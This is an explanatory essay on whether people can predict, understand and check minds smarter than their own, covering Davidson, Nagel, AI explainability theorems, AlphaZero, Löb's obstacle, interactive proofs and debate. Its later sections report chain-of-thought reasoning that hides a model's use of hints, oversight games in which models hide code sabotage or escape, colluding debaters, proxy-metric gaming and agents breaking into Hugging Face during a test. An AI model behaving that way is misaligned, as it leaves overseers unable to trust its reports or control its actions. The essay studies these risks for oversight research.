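One might try to reach an alien scheme in small steps. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. If the Saturnian seemed to tell us that it was, we would have reason to wonder whether we had translated its words correctly.

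*Davidson on Truth, Meaning, and Conceptual Schemes*, a summary of the argument, concludes that there is only one set of concepts, ours. Davidson rejected that conclusion too, writing that if we can't intelligibly say that conceptual schemes are different, we can't intelligibly say that they are one.

Davidson's argument shows at most what we could recognise, which may be less than what exists. Scholars treat Linear A, a script from ancient Crete, as writing although nobody can read it. He could reply that they could translate it with enough evidence, and that they call it writing partly because it resembles a script they can read. But we can also recognise minds by signs other than language. If aliens arrived in a spacecraft, we would have good reason to think them intelligent before anyone had translated a word, and could predict that their ship would reach its destinations.

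A shared language may also not be enough for two minds to understand each other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. There are truths that they could never conceive, and he saw no reason why the rest of us should not have limits too. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* replies that Davidson can accept this, because our language may be able to express truths that we can't conceive, just as a child's language may be able to express truths that the child can't. If so, a more intelligent mind could speak perfect English and still say things that no human could grasp.

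### Knowing what it is like

Even if people could predict another mind perfectly, they would still not know what it is like to have that mind. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, argued that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Bats find their way by listening for the echoes of their own cries. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic or catching insects in the dark, but this shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

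Zoologists can still predict a good deal about bats. They know, for example, that a hunting bat calls faster as it closes in on an insect, even though they don't know what the echoes are like for the bat. Conversely, someone who knows exactly what it is like to be jealous may have no idea what a jealous friend will do.

Nagel's barrier therefore has little to do with intelligence. Bats are less intelligent than people, and we still don't know what it is like to be one. The barrier also doesn't depend on how many minds are possible, since it could arise between just two.

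For an artificial mind, there may be nothing of this kind to know. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) tends to think that a machine could have human-level intelligence without being conscious. He suggests that aspects of consciousness that occur together in people might occur separately in a machine, which could be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. A predictor could know exactly how such a machine responds to damage without knowing whether it feels pain. Not knowing this would matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to treat the machine, but it wouldn't make the machine's behavior harder to predict.

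## Can the reasoning of a smarter mind be explained to a weaker one?

A smarter mind could probably explain many of its decisions to a weaker one well enough to be useful, though not completely. The best-known arguments that it couldn't are about complete explanations, which people seldom give one another.

### Accurate or simple

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two claims about superintelligent systems. Unexplainability means that for certain decisions, no explanation is both 100 percent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100 percent accurate explanation. Read literally, these are the same claim, but he supports them with different arguments. He argues for unexplainability by saying that an explainer has to give up either accuracy or simplicity,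 and for incomprehensibility by saying that human listeners aren't intelligent enough. He exempts simple cases such as noughts and crosses.

His example of the first problem is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred facts and the network's weights would be useless to the applicant. Naming only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

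Sometimes, though, two facts are enough to explain a decision. Suppose a lender's program adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 50. An applicant gets 70 points for her income and repayment record, and the other 98 facts on her form can subtract at most 15 in total. Her income and repayment record therefore guarantee approval, whatever else is on the form. Computer scientists call a set of facts like this a sufficient reason. It is a short and completely accurate explanation of her approval, even though it leaves out most of what the program considered.

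Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose a program approves applicants who answer yes to an odd number of a hundred questions. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so a set of answers guarantees the result only if it includes all hundred. The decision is still easy to explain, because the program's whole rule fits in one sentence. Programs are harder to explain when they have neither a short description nor short reasons for particular decisions, and large neural networks may often be like this.

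Yampolskiy also compares explaining a superintelligence's decision to its human users with explaining to a five-year-old where babies come from. Parents may say that babies come from a seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy, or that a stork brings them. He treats both answers as ways of coping with a listener who can't follow the real one. But the seed-and-egg answer is roughly true, though simplified, so a child who believes it will have less to unlearn later than one who believes the false story about the stork.

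His more formal argument is that a useful explanation must be shorter than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision, and some strings of data can't be compressed without losing information. This is correct, but it doesn't show that a trained network is one of those strings, or that explaining one decision requires describing the whole network. He adds that an AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but would then make worse ones. How much worse depends on the decision. A chess program with several good moves available might lose very little by playing the one that is easiest to explain.

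### What a short explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned the conflict between accuracy and simplicity into a theorem. Rao treats an AI system as a function f that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates it. If K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, and

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language, then there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

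To prove the theorem, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. The shortest program for g would then also be a program for f, so K(f) could be no greater than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. The theorem is therefore true almost by definition, and it doesn't show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how badly.

Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor guide to what people can follow. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so its designers could in principle recreate its network from the rules of chess, the training code and the starting value of a random number generator. Together these would be a perfectly accurate description of AlphaZero, in Rao's sense, and far shorter than the network, but nobody could learn from them why it plays a particular move. Yampolskiy himself quotes a 1998 paper by José Hernández-Orallo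 and Neus Minaya-Collado that distinguishes the amount of information in something from the difficulty of understanding it.

Rao argues that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this is only an upper limit for smooth functions. A table that divides each input's range into ten parts needs 1,000 entries for three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Some smooth functions, such as the average of a hundred numbers, can be explained without a table.

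### When the error is harmless

Most people learn that every fourth year is a leap year. In the full Gregorian rule, years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless they are also divisible by 400. The short rule is simpler, so by Rao's theorem it must sometimes be wrong, and it is wrong for three years in every 400.

The short rule is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so its error is harmless to anyone planning a holiday this century. The same error matters to someone writing software for contracts that run past February 2100, because every date after that month will be a day out.

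Rao calls an explanation local if it only has to be right for inputs near a particular one. The best local explanation can never have a larger worst-case error than the best global explanation of the same complexity, because it has fewer inputs to get right. A person whose mortgage application was rejected usually wants a local explanation. Rao also concludes that regulators can't demand unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow and negligible error all at once. The theorem about short explanations doesn't establish this, because it is consistent with a short explanation being wrong on only one input in a billion.

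An explanation that fails in only one case in a billion can still be dangerous if somebody looks for that case. Suppose a bank's program refuses all payments above $10,000, except those with one nine-digit reference number. For customers who choose reference numbers at random, "It refuses payments above $10,000" is almost always correct, but a thief who discovers the number can get a large payment through every time. Yao's worry about AI systems that look for rare cases to exploit therefore applies to explanations too.

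### Proofs that nobody can follow

For Yampolskiy, the ideal explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen, for example, by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single line of play, which a club player could follow. If the opponent has three legal replies at each of the 11 turns before mate, the proof has 3¹¹, or 177,147, lines. The club player could check any one of them but couldn't keep them all in mind.

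A good chess teacher would look for an idea that covers many lines of play at once, such as that the king can never leave the corner. Sometimes nobody can find one. In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed a database of perfect play for chess positions with seven pieces. In some positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate, and even grandmasters can't see the point of many of them. The researchers built the database by working backwards from checkmates, so no smarter mind chose the moves that people can't follow.

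Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He pairs decisions with mathematical conjectures and explanations with proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation because some true conjectures have no proof. He admits that the pairing need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, which makes it hard to apply the conclusion to any real decision. If an AI acted on a conjecture that nobody could prove, it would have no proof either, but it could still explain why it thought the conjecture was likely to be true.

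His argument from IQ is weaker. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult a concept is. With an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 10²³ would score above 250, so we would expect none of the eight billion people alive to do so.

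A more plausible obstacle is memory. Yampolskiy notes that people can keep only about seven items in mind, while a machine might manage a trillion. He compares people to finite automata, simple machines with a fixed amount of memory. A finite automaton can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long formulas, because it eventually runs out of memory to count them, but a machine with more memory can. He accepts that with infinite time, people would in theory belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence, but concludes that they would still fail in practice.

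### Are some truths closed to human minds?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be understood, limited only by speed and memory. He calls people "universal explainers". A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. In his view, a superintelligence might think faster and remember more, but people could use computers to catch up.

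Someone who ran Deep Blue's program on paper wouldn't necessarily see why its moves were good, so the comparison with computers doesn't settle the matter. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always turn such a calculation into an explanation they understand. Speed may also matter more than "only" suggests. At 250 words a minute, reading an explanation of a trillion words would take about 7,600 years.

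The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some limits would remain even with unlimited time. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Dogs are closed to the properties of electrons, and he thinks people are closed to the answers to several old philosophical problems, including free will and how the brain produces consciousness. He believes these problems have ordinary scientific answers that people can't reach, because the human mind understands things by breaking them into parts and finding laws for how the parts combine. He thinks consciousness can't be understood that way.

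Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. Representational closure means that people cannot produce a true theory of something. Psychological closure means that they cannot intuitively grasp the true theory. They argue that McGinn claims the first but gives evidence only for the second, such as the bewilderment people feel when they think about consciousness. The table shows the four possible combinations, with examples added.

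| Can they produce the true theory? | Do they feel they understand? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true theory | People and steam engines |
| No | No | Dogs and electrons |
| No | Yes, but a false theory | Philosophers who say they have explained consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| Yes | No | Physicists and quantum mechanics |

Quantum mechanics predicts some measurements to about ten decimal places, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understood it. If he was right, people can discover, test and use a theory they can't grasp intuitively. This supports Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, though it doesn't show that a theory of consciousness is within reach. The distinction would matter much less if people couldn't use a theory until it made intuitive sense.

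A well-confirmed theory of consciousness would count against McGinn, provided he couldn't dismiss it as explaining the problem away, as he does existing theories. The failure to find one so far is only weak evidence for him, since mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Wiles succeeded. It would count against Deutsch if a superintelligence patiently tried to teach people an idea and always failed, even when they had computers and as much time as they wanted. However, he could always say that they needed more time, which makes his view difficult to test.

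A superintelligence might put its listeners in either of the last two rows of the table, by giving them a theory that predicts correctly but never feels intelligible, or a satisfying explanation that is false. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to a person's mental capacity. A listener's feeling of having understood is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has worked. A better test is whether the listener can do something they couldn't do before.

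### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, which plays far better than any human and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its trained network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use ideas that people don't have, or they may store familiar ideas in a form the researchers' method missed.

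In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They published a journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with others it had considered and rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers z, at each step. They then searched for another list, v, made up mostly of zeros, for which

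v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. Such a v may pick out something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. Reversing the inequality finds things it was trying to avoid. Schut and colleagues call each v a concept.

The researchers kept only concepts that passed two tests. First, another AI program had to get better at the relevant kind of position after studying examples of the concept. Second, the concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. The second test can't prove that an idea is new to people, because a grandmaster may know an idea without having had the chance to play it.

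In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn and press the attack. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The plan gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues (2023) taught the concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to find the best continuation in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally tried to solve new positions that used the same concepts. The table gives their reported scores. The last column gives the number of puzzles that best fits the percentages.

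| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but by only 11 puzzles in total, and the first accounts for five of those. Even if the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of players who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's choices. The second set of puzzles might have been easier, or the players might have got used to the format. They might also have learned only that the answer was usually a quiet, unnatural-looking move. Schut and colleagues also report that the teaching failed to convey one concept.

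The grandmasters' comments make it more likely that they had learned something real. According to Schut and colleagues, the comments showed that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that went against traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations, which AlphaZero lacks, about which ideas matter in which positions. If so, grandmasters had missed some of these concepts only because they weren't looking for them.

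The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded any concept that another program couldn't learn. The grandmasters they taught were also the people closest to AlphaZero in ability, and a club player might have learned nothing. The grandmasters learned from examples because the researchers found it difficult to put the concepts into words without oversimplifying them. A player can learn to find the right move this way without being able to fully explain why it is right.

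### Reading a language model's reasons

Language models, unlike AlphaZero, can give their reasons in words. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text always matched the process that produced the answer, people could read a model's reasons directly.

The reasoning a model writes out doesn't always match how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions that contained hints about the answer, such as a note claiming to reveal it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was 39 percent. Both models are now several generations old.

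Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to find out how it reaches an answer. Another Anthropic team traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The model had probably learned that description from human writing, and it could give the description without using the method itself.

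People also give wrong explanations of their own actions. Yampolskiy mentions experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for things they had already done. He takes this as a sign that no sufficiently complex intelligence can fully explain itself. But the addition example shows that an outsider can sometimes find the real reason when the system gives the wrong one.

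Outsiders often can't do this. The team that studied Haiku said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse. Karvonen and colleagues found that the interpretability tools they tested didn't improve predictions of a model's behaviour, but *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations did.

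In mid-2025, Gizmodo reports, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described reading chains of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking its design further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning steps at all. People would be unable to follow reasoning that such a model never put into words, even if the model were no more intelligent than they are.

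## Can one rely on an agent whose moves one cannot predict?

People can rely on an agent even if they can't predict its moves or follow its reasoning. They can judge its design before it acts, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or check its results before using them, as someone tests a new key in the lock.

### Approving a successor in advance

Vinge's principle also applies to machines that build other machines. Arbital points out that whoever approves a more intelligent successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do. The approval therefore has to take a general form:

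for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a meets condition C.

A programmer can rely on an unpredictable program to meet a simple condition. If the last step of a chess program discards every illegal move, the programmer knows that every move it plays will be legal, even without being able to predict any of them.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the term Vingean reflection for reasoning about a more intelligent agent whose moves one cannot predict. They think people may build a generally intelligent system that then builds or becomes a superintelligence, in which case the result would depend on how well the original system judged its successor. They think existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an AI general commanding a whole war would be much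 harder to verify because it would have more freedom to come up with unexpected strategies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares and Fallenstein worked, studied agents that use formal proofs to judge their successors. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs, but describes proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

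### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The obvious argument for approving the successor is:

1. If the successor takes an action, it has proved from the axioms that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

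The agent can't prove the second step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can prove S itself. His proof uses a self-referential statement, L, "If L is provable, then S is true."

1. Suppose the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
2. If L is provable, the axioms can also prove that it is, because anyone can check a proof step by step. L and the fact that L is provable together imply S, so S is provable too.
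3. By the first step, S is then true. So if L is provable, S is true.
4. That is exactly what L says, so this reasoning is a proof of L.
5. L is therefore provable, and it follows that S is true. The axioms have now proved S.

Now let S be "action a is safe". The agent can trust the successor's proof about a in advance only if it can already prove that a is safe. But the agent wanted a successor partly to avoid working through every action itself. The agent can't solve the problem by assuming that its own axioms, including this new assumption, prove only truths, because it could then take S to be "0 = 1" and prove that too.

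The obstacle arises even between an agent and its own past self, so it has little to do with intelligence. *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later, the agent reads the note and can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

People don't face this obstacle when they judge a machine whose axioms they already accept as sound. The extra assumption of soundness lets them approve any number of machines that rely on those axioms. An agent can likewise approve a successor with weaker axioms than its own. But according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), each generation can then prove less than the one before, which is a poor way to build increasingly capable machines.

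### How far the proposed solutions got

A design called Marcello's Waterfall lets this chain of weaker successors continue forever, but it can lead to endless procrastination. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. It trusts tomorrow's version of itself to make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses it.

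Another design, model polymorphism, avoids both problems. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs. This requires assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite numbers so big that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove they exist. An agent that uses the design also can't save time by doing what an identical agent has just worked out, because it trusts a copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one.

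*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. This makes the successor easier to trust, but unable to do most of what anyone would want it for. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that remain consistent.

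An agent may also be able to trust itself without certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) finds this plausible for a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it meets new arguments. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected value never strictly prefers to modify itself. It has to know that it will choose by the same rule later, but not what it will do.

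One very strong assumption is that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that the assumption almost violates Vinge's principle. They also limit each self-modification to changing the agent's response to one observation. They call their proofs sketches and say such theorems have "a long way to go" before they offer much practical advice. Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that an agent keeps its goals, not that the goals are good.

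An agent can avoid Löb's theorem by checking each proof itself instead of trusting them all in advance. If the successor supplies a proof that an action is safe, the agent can check it and reach the same conclusion. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes that programs that rewrite themselves should have to supply a proof with every change. The agent has to check every proposal, but this may take far less work than coming up with one.

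### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to factorise 829,348,951. If they try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the prime numbers, they will succeed on the 1,000th attempt, with 7,919. But if someone else claims that

829,348,951 = 7,919 × 104,729,

they can confirm it with one multiplication.

The difference in difficulty between multiplying and factoring grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but if the primes are well chosen, no published method would let an existing computer recover them from the product in a human lifetime. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. Multiplying the proposed factors checks them equally well whether they come from a superintelligence or a lucky guess, even if the source is dishonest.

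Many true claims have no proof this short. A proof that White can force checkmate in 12 moves, for example, may have to cover 177,147 lines of play.

### Questions that a stronger mind can't prepare for

In the 1980s computer scientists found that a verifier can sometimes check such claims by asking random questions. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited time. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim of the relevant kind, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

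For example, a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend will be right every time. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the friend can't work out how the coin landed.

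A verifier can check a long calculation in a similar way. Take the formula f(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, its four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which add up to 9. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 10.

1. The verifier asks for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x. The correct answer is 5x + 2, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The prover needs them to add up to 10, so it answers 6x + 2.
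2. The verifier picks a random value for x, such as 7. The prover's formula gives 44, so the prover now has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 44. The real total is 37.
3. The verifier asks for f(7, y) as a formula in y. The correct answer is 23y + 7. The prover needs a total of 44, so it answers 30y + 7.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, such as 5. The prover's formula gives 157. The verifier calculates f(7, 5) directly, gets 122 and rejects the claim.

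The prover can avoid detection only if one of its false formulas gives the same value as the correct one at the number the verifier picks. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks each number from a billion possibilities, the prover has at most about two chances in a billion. For a similar formula with 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, far too many to add up, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one direct calculation.

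Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir built on their work to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that these two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a verifier whenever the answer is yes, with the verifier's running time growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains those a computer can answer with the same limit on its memory but no limit on its time. Both include the question of who can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

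So if a superhuman Hex player claims that a position is won, a person with an ordinary computer could, in principle, confirm the claim without going through every line of play, though they might still have no idea why the position is won. The theorem also doesn't provide the prover. For the hardest questions, the prover might need far more computing power than any real machine has, however intelligent that machine is.

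### Debate, and what happens as the gap grows

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a less formal method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In the checkmate example, one system would choose White's moves and the other would choose Black's replies. The judge would have to follow only one line of play, because the system playing Black should find a way out if there was one.

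Debate works only if both systems try to win, because if they cooperate, they may deceive the judge together. A false answer must also be harder to defend than a true one, and the judge must be able to tell who is right once the argument has narrowed to a single point. These conditions are reasonable to expect in a debate about a forced checkmate, but much less certain in one about economic policy, where the false answer may be easier to argue for.

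Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models supervise stronger ones in debate and three other games. In each game a player called Houdini tries to defeat oversight and a player called the Guard tries to stop it. They gave every model a rating for each role, using the formula chess players use:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

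where H and G are the ratings of Houdini and the Guard. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. It wins 24 percent of the time if Houdini is 200 points ahead, 9 percent at 400 points and 1 percent at 800.

A model's rating in a game doesn't always rise in step with its general ability, which Engels and colleagues rated separately. They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that nested oversight succeeds when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the original Guard's.

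| Game | The Guard's task | Who gains from greater general ability? | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two models is right | The Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both, but the Guard more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | Both, but Houdini more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulation | The Guard | 9.4% |

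The rates fall further for larger gaps. Nesting doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. If Houdini is 400 points stronger than the Guard and the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds 9.1 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 5.8 percent of the time. If the game instead gives the Guard an advantage worth 400 points, the overall success rate is 50 percent with one step, 57.7 percent with two and 52.0 percent with four.

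These figures are better evidence that the type of task matters than that oversight of a real system would fail nine times in ten. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In Backdoor Code, more capable models did better because more of their sabotaged programs worked, not because they hid the sabotage better. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Still, even the debate result is far too low to rely on debate alone.

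### Hundreds of proofs that nobody predicted

Mathematicians now have a large practical example of checking a machine's results. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

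A mathematician would have had to solve the problem first to predict one of these proofs, but nobody needs to predict a proof that they can check. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. It doesn't matter how intelligent or honest the author of a Lean proof is, just as it doesn't with a factorisation. How often the model fails doesn't matter either, as long as someone can separate the correct proofs from the others.

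Checking soon found mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts on October 7 because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version at that point, which left the rest for people to check by reading.

Mathematicians had not yet confirmed some of the claims, including the most famous ones. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. An independent advisory group of mathematicians consulted by OpenAI about the release had not endorsed the findings. Experts often need months or years to review a major result.

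Even when a proof passes in Lean, people must still check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept an easy, correct proof of the wrong statement. Passing in Lean also doesn't show that a result is new or important, or give anyone an understanding of it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will fund workshops on understanding the major results. Mathematicians may need such workshops even for proofs that a computer has fully checked.

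### When nobody can write down the condition

This approach suits mathematics because a mathematical statement is usually precise before anyone proves it. Most real tasks can't be specified so precisely. Nobody can write down an exact condition for a good economic policy or a fair settlement of a war, so nobody can prove that a design will always meet it or run a program to check the result. Even if harm were defined exactly, no algorithm could detect it in every program, although developers might still prove that a particular system is harmless.

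People can ask for a condition that is easier to measure than what they want, but an agent may satisfy that condition without doing what they wanted. If a government asks for unemployment below 4 percent, an agent could achieve it by changing who counts as unemployed. A more intelligent agent would probably find more of these loopholes, including some the government never thought of.

A condition on the result also does not cover how the agent reached it. The factors of a number are correct even if a program broke into someone else's computer to find them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, a correct answer to the test question would not have revealed the attack. The operators would have needed separate conditions on what the agents could do during the test.

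Checking must also come before the result does any damage. Unlike a false proof, which a mathematician can throw away, a drug can't be taken back once a patient has swallowed it. In such cases the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, but this helps only if the doctor can judge the proposal. Testing a new drug on a few volunteers may reveal its immediate effects but miss one that appears ten years later.

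People can often define part of a bad result even when nobody can define a good one. For example, an investor who can't say what makes a good trade can put $10,000 in an account that can't borrow, and let a program trade with it. Whatever the program buys, the investor can't lose more than $10,000, provided the program can't reach any other account.
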